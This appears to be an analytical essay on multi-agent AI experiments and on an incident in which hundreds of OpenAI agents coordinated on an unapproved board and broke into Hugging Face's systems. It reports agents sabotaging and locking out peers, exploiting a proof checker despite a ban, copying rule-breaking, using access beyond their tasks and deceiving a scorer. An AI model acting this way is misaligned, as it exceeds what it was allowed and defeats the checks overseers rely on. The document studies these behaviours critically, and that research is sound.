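The results for large teams are less certain. Wang and colleagues ran each team size above ten only one to five times. At the two largest sizes, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, which may have made it harder for agents to find useful work.

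### Better results or faster ones

More agents can also reach the same result sooner. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the system card (Anthropic's published report) for Claude Opus 5.5 showed the largest improvement between one agent and ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

Economists often assume that n people working together do the work of n^λ people, where λ is 1 if they don't slow each other down. The newsletter quotes Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, who estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. At 0.6, ten agents would work about four times as fast as one, and 100 agents about 16 times as fast. Each unit of work would then cost more than six times as much with 100 agents as with one.

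*Understanding AI* also describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams scored higher than individual agents on some benchmarks, even when the individuals had plenty of time. A team also finished one task that no individual agent did. The paper appears to be *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), in which identical agents work in one file system and report progress in a common log. Each agent claims a numbered slot by creating a folder, which only one agent can do for each slot. It then has to declare an approach that differs from those already claimed.

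That rule could improve results by making the attempts less alike, even if no agent learned anything from the log. A useful control would be to give the same list of approaches to agents working separately. If they did as well as the team, the benefit would come from the variety of approaches, not from the agents' later messages.

Teams can also use much more computing than solo agents, and they don't always do better. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams wrote better programs than solo agents, but they made more than twice as many tool calls and took longer. Their gains were largest on easy tasks, whereas Wang and colleagues' teams gained most where lone agents rarely succeeded. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Even with two to three times as much computing,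 the team only matched the single agent's score of 73.9 per cent. Contact between agents probably helps most when they can build on each other's partial results and check them as they go.

### 266 flaws against 21

Anthropic's search for software flaws shows how a comparison can exaggerate the effect of letting agents communicate. The 45 agents with a shared forum, all built on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws in 15 open-source projects. Separate agents built on the same model found 21.

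The 45 agents in contact with each other found about three times as many flaws per million tokens as the separate agents, about 9.9 compared with 3.2. Their total was nearly 13 times as large, but they also used more tokens, 27 million compared with 6.5 million.

The two groups also searched different code. Anthropic told the separate agents to look in each project's core directories, while the 45 agents could look anywhere and found roughly half of their flaws outside those directories. Within the core directories, Anthropic judges that the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw. This comparison isn't perfect either, since the 45 agents also used tokens elsewhere, and flaws may become harder to find once agents have reported the obvious ones.

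The separate agents found 21 flaws, and 12 of these were also among the 266 that the other group found. Combining the results would therefore raise the total to only 275. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because only those 12 flaws appeared in both sets, but they make up more than half of what the separate agents found.

The forum may still have helped. Agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and they could avoid repeating each other's discoveries. Suppose 45 separate agents each find one of 100 equally obvious flaws at random. They will find about 36 different flaws on average, because some agents will find the same one. If they can see what the others have reported and look for something else, they can find 45.

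Anthropic could measure this by running 45 agents with the same prompt and access to the same 15 projects, but giving each agent its own empty forum. Each group would have 27 million tokens, and the same reviewing agent would remove invalid and duplicate reports from both groups' results.

### Messages and traces

Blocking messages is not enough to isolate agents that work in the same place. Ants coordinate without meeting by leaving scent trails that others follow, a process biologists call stigmergy. Agents can similarly respond to a file or a machine that another agent has left behind.

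Pal, Wang and Buehler (2026) of MIT studied such traces in SwarmWorld, a simulated landscape with natural materials and periodic droughts, storms and pollution. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, 200 agents with no assigned roles had to gather materials, build devices and write the programs that control them, so that the environment could better withstand these shocks. The study had four conditions:

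| Condition | Messages, teaching and trade | Copying other agents' programs | Shared landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No communication | No | Yes | Yes |
| No explicit culture | No | No | Yes |
| Isolated search | No | No | No |

Each row removes one more form of contact. Comparing the first two rows measures the effect of messages, and comparing the second and third measures the effect of inherited programs. Agents in the third row could still notice that a resource had run low or that a new machine had appeared. The isolated search placed 100 agents in 100 separate worlds with equal opportunities to make decisions, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

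Agents could improve on each other's work through traces alone. One agent built a device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary of the research, notes that most reuse began with an agent observing an existing device, not with a message.

The researchers then removed all the agents and measured how well the devices kept working through further disasters. The shared world without explicit culture scored 0.0446, about 25 per cent more than the isolated search, which scored 0.0356. Isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single best device, as expected when researchers can pick the best of 100 attempts.

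A score for a whole collection of devices may favour a shared world because many agents can add devices to it, while an isolated world contains only one agent's work. Putting the devices from all 100 isolated worlds on one map would help separate this advantage from the benefit of responding to other agents' traces. Messages had less consistent effects. According to Envisioning, the additional forms of contact increased collaboration, but whether they made the devices work better depended on the measure and the timescale.

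### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, the team and the separate runs should use the same total compute, including what agents use to read messages and check each other's work. Equal numbers of agents won't guarantee this if the team's agents write more. If speed also matters, researchers should report results at several points in time, since a large team may be ahead of the separate runs after two hours but even with them after ten.

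Teams and solo runs also need the same selection rule. If a program picks the best of a team's twenty submissions, it should also pick the best of twenty submissions from separate solo runs. Comparing the team's best result with an average solo run would attribute a gain from selection to contact between agents.

The condition without contact has to block messages, shared files and other traces, while leaving each agent's instructions and tools unchanged. Researchers can then restore one form of contact at a time, as in SwarmWorld, to find out which forms matter.

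A team that still comes out ahead has benefited from coupling, because contact between agents is the only thing the separate runs lack, but its agents may not have cared about the team. An agent that wants only a high score for itself has good reason to read a forum and copy the best solution there. Posting a solution is stronger evidence that an agent cares about the team, because it takes time and mainly helps others. To test this, researchers could keep the forum but tell some agents that only their own submission counts and others that only the team's best submission counts. If the first group posted much less, posting would depend at least partly on the goal the agents were given. If both groups posted equally often, the habit might come from training, since OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents.

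In all these experiments, researchers chose the task. The scores can measure how well the agents pursued it together, but they would look the same if an agent had proposed the task on the forum and the others had adopted it. To learn where a goal came from, an investigator has to find where it first appeared in the agents' instructions, messages or reasoning.

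## One model under shared and opposed goals

Researchers can give copies of one model the same goal or conflicting goals and compare how the copies behave. Because the researchers assign the goals, they don't have to search logs to find where a goal came from. If nothing else changes and there are enough runs to average out chance, any difference in behaviour comes from the goals.

### Three languages for one program

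In Anthropic's migration experiment, three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a Python program in a different programming language. Each copy had its own machine, and the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, no copy knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several models.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, for example by locking each other out of the shared machine or shutting down each other's programs. At least at first, the assumption was wrong. Each agent made it after seeing its work disappear, but the others were only following their own instructions.

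Anthropic sorted the episodes into four kinds by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled.

Based on 120 episodes, the true rate of truces for Mythos 5 is probably at least 94 per cent. But this figure describes only how episodes ended. In some, one agent first won by force and later reversed the lockout, so an observer who saw only the final state would see cooperation and not know the agents had fought.

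Identical weights did not give the copies a shared goal. The conflicting instructions are the obvious reason they fought, but every model received the same kind of conflicting instructions, so the difference in how often they made peace comes from the models themselves.

A useful control would be to tell all three copies to use the same language. If they still overwrote each other's unfinished work and started a feud, much of the trouble would come from sharing a machine with unknown agents. Another control would be to keep the different languages but tell the agents about each other from the start.

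The truces can also be read in more than one way. In many of them, agents apologised, removed their sabotage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a tournament to see which version of the program performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, so it was still pursuing its own assignment. But the losing agents conceded and gave up on what their users had asked for.

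Conceding set back the losers' own tasks, but that doesn't mean they had come to want the Rust version to succeed. They may have been keeping a promise or expecting to lose a longer fight. To find out, Anthropic could give a losing agent an easy chance to reinstall its own version when the others couldn't stop it. An agent that had conceded only because it expected to lose would probably take the chance.

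### One hundred provers

Copies of a model can also end up on opposite sides when their instructions are nearly identical. In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to the technology site tbreak, they asked 100 agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro to collaborate on 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from easy exercises to unsolved problems. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Indian Express notes that, unlike the agents in July's attack on Hugging Face, they had an authorised message board. They could also send private messages and read a library that automatically published every accepted proof.

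The researchers told every agent that its proofs had to be genuine and that attempts to get around the checker would earn no credit. After 57 minutes, when the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the checker. That agent's invalid proofs went into the library, where other agents found them and learned the method. Within 27 minutes, the checker had accepted "solutions" to the other 34 problems.

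| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the shortcut despite the ban |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on genuine proofs and never noticed |

The 14 per cent in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* is a share of all 100 agents, including 62 that never faced the choice because they didn't know about the shortcut. Of the 38 that knew, 14 (37 per cent) used it. Even this figure may not apply to a typical agent, because the agents that read the library may have differed from those that didn't.

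The cheating spread mainly through coupling. Nobody found the flaw in the first 57 minutes, and The Next Web reports that agents copied the method from the library into their own notes. It is less clear why so many agents objected. Some may have been responding to warnings, since one whistleblower messaged three peers and another posted on the public board. But copies of a model that usually objects to cheating would also object without being warned. As with the branch names, researchers could check the logs to see which agents objected before reading any warning.

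The agents' incentives also conflicted with the instruction to collaborate. Each problem closed permanently once the checker accepted a solution, so an agent working on a genuine proof could lose the problem to one using the shortcut. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that some agents began to treat the checker's decisions as the real rules. One of these agents had feared the penalty, but after seeing invalid proofs go unpunished, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

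Some objectors gave up their chance of credit. An agent called prover-rho confirmed privately that the shortcut worked, declined to use it, warned the others and quit. Another, prover-beta, stopped proving theorems until someone restored the system's integrity. These sacrifices may have been small, because few problems were left, and they had no effect on the outcome. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers' explanation that agents could not remove false proofs or punish anyone, and that nobody monitored the complaints channel during the run.

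### How copies diverge

Copies of a model can become different even when no one gives them different goals. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024) describes ten agents on a grid, all using the same Llama 2 model and starting with no personality or memories. Each agent received messages only from agents within five squares. They started at random positions, so they read different messages, which led to different actions and memories.

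A longer history can have a larger effect. In all ten runs reported in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), fifty agents with memories but no assigned goal first mixed widely and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Both an agent's persona and its accumulated memories could affect its behaviour. An observer who saw only the later rounds might mistake the pairs for alliances.

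DeepMind's agents differed in at least four ways: they sampled different tokens, read different messages, met events in a different order, and started from slightly different contexts because their mathematical personas were randomly assigned. These differences affect one another. For example, unlucky sampling can lead an agent into a slow proof, so that it loses the problem to a cheater and opens the library to see how the cheater did it, while an agent that finishes its proof first never looks.

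Agents with similar experiences did not always make the same choice. Prover-beta discovered the cheating after losing a difficult problem, and it protested. Prover-nu tried to compete "with math alone", lost problems to cheaters and then joined them. Their personas, the exact text they had read or a few randomly sampled tokens could each explain the difference.

A little algebra shows why the group sizes can't settle this. Let h be an agent's history, meaning everything in its context when it learns of the shortcut, including its persona. Let q(h) be the probability that an agent with that history cheats, and let q̄ be the average of q(h) over all the agents that learn of it. Count cheating as 1 and not cheating as 0. The variance of the agents' choices then splits into two parts:

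q̄(1 − q̄) = average of q(h)(1 − q(h)) + variance of q(h)

The first part comes from random draws after the agent learns of the shortcut, and the second comes from differences between histories. With q̄ = 0.37, the total is 0.233, but it can divide in very different ways:

| Probability of cheating | Part due to later draws | Part due to history |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 for every agent | 0.233 | 0 |
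| 0.64 for half the agents, 0.10 for the others | 0.160 | 0.073 |
| 1 for 37% of agents, 0 for the others | 0 | 0.233 |

In each case, we would expect about 14 of the 38 agents to cheat. Which ones cheat is random in the first case, but is determined by each agent's history in the last.

Researchers could tell these cases apart with the resampling method from the blackmail study, running 100 continuations from each agent's context at the moment it learns of the shortcut. If prover-nu cheats in 40 of its 100 continuations and prover-beta in 35, the original difference between them was mostly luck. If the counts are 98 and 2, the difference came from their histories. Researchers could then swap the personas, remove a message or reverse the order of the two messages to find out which part of the history mattered.

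Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School has tested the effect of messages directly. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), his preprint covers 17 experiments with six models. Agents had programming tasks with a faulty automatic test, which they were allowed to report but not circumvent. In one experiment, 94 per cent of agents broke this rule after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4 per cent of those whose shared records contained only legitimate work, a difference too large for sampling to explain.

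Far fewer of the informed agents cheated in DeepMind's run, but the models and tasks were different. Among Vaid's models, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised that the test was faulty in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut, while others were much more susceptible. After Vaid planted a violation in networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11 to 30 per cent over successive rounds. Warnings from other agents limited the spread.

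### Agents told who their teammates are

The agents in the migration experiment had conflicting goals. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a group of agents with the same goal and varies what they know about each other. The researchers simulated a social network of 50 agents, all using Llama 3.3 70B. Some were campaigners who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, and the rest played ordinary users. The researchers ran each of three conditions ten times, for 50 rounds per run.

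In the "common goal" condition, campaigners knew the aim but not who else shared it. In the "teammate awareness" condition, their prompt also listed the other campaigners. In the "collective decision-making" condition, they had this list and held a private discussion every five rounds. Each campaigner proposed three strategies, and a separate agent ranked the proposals and sent the five most popular back to the group.

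| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' re-shares that went to other campaigners | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Density of links between campaigners | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reciprocity of those links | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in the posts they re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

On network density (the share of possible links that exist) and reciprocity (the share of links that run both ways), campaigners who knew their teammates did at least as well as those who also held discussions. Orlando and colleagues conclude that revealing who shares a goal can produce nearly as much coordination as explicit deliberation.

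That conclusion is too broad for the last two rows. Naming teammates increased text similarity by only a fifth as much as collective decisions did, and re-sharing of the same posts by a little over a third as much. The gap in re-sharing was similar in a single larger simulation with 100 campaigners among 500 agents, where overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.32 with named teammates and to 0.40 with collective decisions.

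The prompt in the teammate condition listed teammates' accounts, but it also said that campaigners "must actively coordinate" with them and that coordination was "not optional". Orlando and colleagues describe the conditions as differing only in the information available to agents, but this one also instructed agents to help each other. The experiment therefore can't show that agents with a common goal start supporting each other simply because they learn who shares it. A fourth condition could test this by listing the names without the order to coordinate.

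The collective condition has a similar problem. Before each discussion, campaigners received detailed figures on how the group's posts had performed. These figures might have made their posts more alike even if they had never discussed a strategy.

The agents' explanations don't resolve this either. One campaigner wanted to re-share a post because it had "already gained engagement from several teammates". The campaigner may have been supporting the team or copying a popular post. Researchers could add to the list a few accounts that actually promote the rival candidate. Whether a campaigner boosted their posts would show whether it was following the list or pursuing the goal.

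### From assigned goals to observed behaviour

Assigning goals lets researchers measure how often a pattern appears with and without a particular goal, which they can't learn by watching a single group. In the campaign simulation, 83 per cent of campaigners' re-shares went to other campaigners even when none of them knew who the others were. Someone who saw only that figure might reasonably have inferred that the campaigners were working as a team.

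An investigator with a log would learn more about whether campaigners have the list of teammates from re-shares that go to ordinary users than from those that go to other campaigners. A re-share to an ordinary user is more than four times as likely without the list (0.17 / 0.04), while a re-share to another campaigner is only 1.16 times as likely with it (0.96 / 0.83). These rates apply only to this simulation.

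Large groups can make such evidence look stronger than it is. Agents in one run affect each other, so a hundred agents are not a hundred independent observations. If the choices of any two agents in the same run have a correlation of ρ, then m agents are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine. Orlando and colleagues' significance tests have this weakness, because they compare all pairs of agents or posts as if they were independent. For the network measures, the researchers did not report significance because they had only ten runs per condition.

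DeepMind's detailed timeline comes from one run, though tbreak reports that the same kinds of behaviour appeared in others. Knowing the group sizes in those runs would be more useful than knowing that the groups reappeared. If 38 agents learned of the shortcut each time and each independently had a 0.37 probability of cheating, between 8 and 20 would cheat in about 95 per cent of runs. If 2 cheated in one run and 30 in another, the agents were probably influencing each other or responding to something that differed between the runs.

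A prompt also sets only the goal an agent starts with. The losers of the Mythos 5 tournaments abandoned their assignments, and DeepMind's converts dropped a rule they had followed at first. Researchers who compare groups by their original prompts can measure the effects of those prompts, but the agents may be pursuing something else by the end of a run. To help find when the goal changed, researchers could resample from contexts saved at several points in the run, offer the continuations a choice between the original goal and the suspected new one, and look for the point where most begin to choose the new one.

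## The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent its own test task and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Nobody had told them to form a group or attack anyone, so any shared goal must have developed while they were running.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed public account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

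### From separate tasks to a common board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of security tests. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of hidden text called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible by mistake. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the discussion on the agents' message board was about those tasks. If agents had discussed all the tasks equally, the figure would have been 22 per cent. Most agents on the board were therefore probably stuck in the same way before they had any contact with each other.

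OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 7 July. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack used an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents installed software through one internal service, where they could see traces of each other's activity. Late on 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for ideas on the service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

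The first agent's post gave many others the idea of messaging, but the agent seems to have mistaken this coupling for a coincidence. As Wijk and colleagues paraphrase its reasoning, it thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It was partly right, because other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier without its knowledge.

OpenAI's agents had done something similar before. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, reports that they were leaving each other notes during training runs in May. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the old messages, accidentally running a version of the test that removes a channel. New messages appeared within a day of the restart. The agents using the rebuilt service had started after the rebuild, so they were not members of the old group looking for a new channel. More likely,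 similar models with similar tasks found the same use for the same service. This counts against Anderson's use of the case to argue that clearing out such groups favours those with the most persistent goals.

### Names, replies and mailboxes

Agents began their messages with the letters "zz", usually followed by a word such as ASK or ANSWER. Many messages also named the sender and recipient and gave a heading for the reply. Agents often named themselves after their tasks. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841 after the program and flaw it had to work on.

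Agents with the same task could have similar names, and on 13 July one of them reported that it had accidentally posted as another. At least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures and signed 429 messages by the end of the day. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Agents that found the board later also began signing their messages.

An investigator who only counted the agents' personal mailboxes could not have told which were copied and which were invented independently. One agent set up a mailbox on 9 July and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list too crowded and had the same idea, which Wijk and colleagues believe it did not get from the first. Later, an agent inspected someone else's mailbox, decided to follow the new convention, and created its own. The first two mailboxes probably had a common cause,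 since both agents used one crowded board and may have had the same weights. The last one came from coupling, because its creator had seen another mailbox.

### Coordinators, lanes and quarrels

About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and left it to continue the work. The new agent appears in the published investigation as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed part of its name. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often gave parts of the work to others.

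In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent. PHASEONE[big] was clearly influential, but about 90 per cent of assignments came from other agents, and agents could decline the assignments they received.

Agents also specialised, with some recruiting volunteers for experiments and others monitoring the machines for crashes. During the attack, agents divided the work into what they called "lanes", mostly under new coordinators. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments related to the attack, but seemed to lose interest when the agents found nothing that would help with its own plan.

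One incident resembles the earlier test of blocking a group member. A file that a team needed had disappeared, and the agent responsible for it was not answering. A teammate had a copy, but the team had agreed that only the missing agent should write to that location. The teammate looked at what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and installed its copy. When the missing agent returned, it thanked the teammate and left the file alone. The teammate had weighed the team's rule against the team's need, whereas an agent following a simple rule to fill gaps could have replaced the file without doing so. The teammate's behaviour comes close to meeting Bratman's conditions, which require partners to make their plans fit together and support each other.

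Other attempts at coordination failed. One agent invited objections to a risky proposal, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. Another posted HOLD, the board's word for asking others not to touch something, but later found that someone had changed its work anyway. It suspected a reckless or malicious agent.

### Why agents joined the attack

Within hours of the first post, agents had worked out a general way to obtain the flags. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hundreds of agents worked on deceptive ways to pass the check they expected, and some hoped to learn more about it from Hugging Face's systems.

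The mistaken belief had a common cause in the paper, and agents also passed it on. PHASEONE10841, for example, told its successor that the scorer was strict. Investigators could separate the two influences by counting how many agents stated the belief before first opening the board.

On 11 July, after agents confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then gave two reasons to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it." This looks like the majority effect in the letter-choosing experiments, but the agents on the board also had new information, because another agent's success made the attack more promising for every agent that wanted to know about the scorer.

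The 90 per cent figure covers 533 agents that were active at the time, some of which may have taken part only briefly. About 58 per cent of all the agents that used the board joined, but many of the board's users were not running that day. The board's users were also not typical of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so its peers may only have helped it justify what it was already doing.

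Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A task solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
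| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favours | 21 |

The model also labelled each agent with a main motive. This was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

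An agent that cared only about its own task would have had the two most common reasons. They fit parallel goals, in which each agent wants to pass its own test, but they don't rule out a shared goal, because information about the scorer would help every agent that was stuck. The 21 agents in the last row don't show how many had a shared goal. That row includes returning favours, which a self-interested agent might do, and it could miss agents that supported the group without writing that they meant to.

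Investigators disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. According to *Deviant Machines*, Hugging Face's analysts inferred that the agents were after reference solutions, while OpenAI says most of them already had the correct flags. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (September 2026), a later investigation based on public traces, reports that agents searched Hugging Face's internal chat for information about their evaluation. This is consistent with the agents wanting to understand the scorer, but does not show whether they wanted to do so for themselves or for the group.

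### Risking a task for others

The best evidence for a shared goal comes from what Wijk and colleagues call self-risking experiments. Agents tried things that could end their own runs or make their own tasks impossible to pass, and sent the results to the board. Some arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running, so they could not benefit from it themselves. One described this in its reasoning as altruistic.

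An agent's sacrifice is only as large as what it gives up, however. Let p be the agent's chance of passing its own task, which it loses by volunteering. Suppose that the information raises the chance of each of n other agents by g, and let w be the value the agent places on another agent's success compared with its own. Volunteering is worthwhile if

w × n × g > p

If the information would raise 300 agents' chances of success by one percentage point each, an agent with a 2 per cent chance should volunteer if w is above 0.007, and an agent with a 50 per cent chance should volunteer if w is above 0.17. These numbers are invented, but many of the real volunteers had little budget left or believed that the scorer would reject them anyway. Their choices show that they gave some weight to other agents' success or requests, but it may have been very little.

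The agent that first proposed sending back information about the scorer withdrew from its own experiment minutes before submitting. It thought its flag would probably count and decided the experiment was too risky for its own task. Another agent had a very large budget left and worried about forfeiting its chance. It agreed to go ahead after others urged it to, reasoning that its chances might already be close to zero.

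PHASEONE[big] assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, and recruiters could be insistent. One recruit had promised to run an experiment because it thought it should "obey" the collective, then tried to delay it by two hours. The recruiter replied that the recruit had nothing left to lose, that the result would help hundreds of agents, and that it should keep its promise. The recruit was still reluctant, but concluded that "continuity and fairness says go".

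This is the kind of rebuke Gilbert looks for, and it is better evidence than a rebuke alone because it seems to have affected what the recruit did. But the recruit's reasoning suggests deference as much as concern for the other agents.

Agents also helped when it required less of them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared discoveries even when sharing had no clear benefit to their own tasks, and didn't seem to wait for others to do the work. One agent that had lost its access to Hugging Face no longer needed to report anything, but reported to the board anyway.

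The evidence suggests that some teams on the board had a shared goal in the sense used here, because their members divided up work, adjusted to each other and sometimes put themselves at a disadvantage to help. It does not establish that all 700 attackers had one. Most of those that joined in the busiest hour may have done so because they had parallel goals, held the same false belief and had heard of other agents' success.

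### The agents that held back

One agent saw what others were doing to Hugging Face, judged it malicious and decided not to take part. *Deviant Machines* quotes OpenAI's report on another agent that refused, calling the attack "clearly unethical". A third agent kept using access it should not have had, but refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

Agents could also use the board to restrain one another. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the others for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

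Such restraint was rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. In DeepMind's swarm, by contrast, most agents that learned of the cheating objected to it.

As with DeepMind's agents, researchers would have to resample to find out whether the agents that refused did so because they had read different messages or simply because they had drawn different tokens.

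### Trained to work with other agents

OpenAI had trained some of its models to cooperate. In interviews described by Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve goals together. He called this very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

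Anderson reports that OpenAI also believes a narrower kind of training, in which agents learn to work as helpers for a managing agent, played an important role in making them defer to others. A model with this training could treat an assignment from a stranger on a message board much like one from its manager.

Training had therefore made the agents more likely to ask for help, answer a request or accept a job, although OpenAI had not intended them to cooperate in this test. But a habit of cooperating does not give agents a lasting common aim. An agent with this habit might help whoever writes to it and take its aim from the message. The test described earlier, sending the same request from outside the project, could show whether this happened.

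The agents' aims were also narrow. Anderson points out that the group stayed focused on its evaluation and did not move on to something more ambitious. He also cites the UK's AI Security Institute's report that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs. Anthropic may use similar training, so this case can't show whether such coordination would appear without that training.

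Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, tried to reproduce the incident with publicly available models. They tested one agent at a time and used a program to leave notes that appeared to come from other agents. An agent that lacked a file it needed for its task could reply to ask for help, but agents seldom did. Agents asked for help much more often when the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that the model had been trained to collaborate with other agents.

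The researchers call this a rough approximation of the effect of training, which seems right, since the line is an instruction that collaboration is appropriate and the experiment tests that instruction more directly than it tests training. Differences between models may be more informative. In another part of the experiment, two closely related models responded very differently to signs that other agents were present. GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents in 2 per cent of runs, while its successor, GLM 5.3, did so in 92 per cent and often went on to share what it had found.

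### "Swarm" and "hivemind"

Many accounts call the agents a swarm, as did some of the agents themselves. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* defines a swarm as a group of AIs that work together toward a shared goal. By that definition, calling the Hugging Face agents a swarm assumes that they shared a goal.

The article includes two different descriptions. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, compares a swarm to a colony of bees that work for the hive and might be "better viewed as having one single mind". Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains people in cybersecurity, describes a group that divides work, leaves notes and changes its approach when something fails. Lee's description fits the board well and doesn't claim that the agents share a mind.

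*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) describes the agents as a complex society with a group identity, a dialect, a merit-based hierarchy and a willingness to self-sacrifice. The board's conventions, coordinators and volunteers support much of this description. Critics object that the word "swarm" makes a technical development sound frightening or too human. Understanding AI defends the word because the agents were mostly copies of one model working together. OpenAI used plainer language in its report, writing that agents can "collaborate through unapproved channels", according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

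"Swarm" is a reasonable word for a large group that coordinates without central control, but "hivemind" is misleading because it implies a single mind. Recruiters had to persuade other agents. The agents also bargained, impersonated each other by accident, overwrote each other's work and sometimes refused requests.

The agents' use of "we" is also weak evidence of a group identity. The agent with the large remaining budget used "we" to mean itself. It wrote about what "we" had left and whether a sacrifice would forfeit "our" chance, and it contrasted this with the benefit to the team.

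Anderson suggests two ways to describe the group's misconduct. Contact with the others may have made each agent behave worse, or the group may itself be an agent that is less well aligned than its members. The first description is easier to test, because researchers can compare the same agent's decisions with and without the other agents' messages. To support the second, they would have to show that treating the group as one agent predicts something that its members' separate goals and messages don't.

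### Gaps in the evidence

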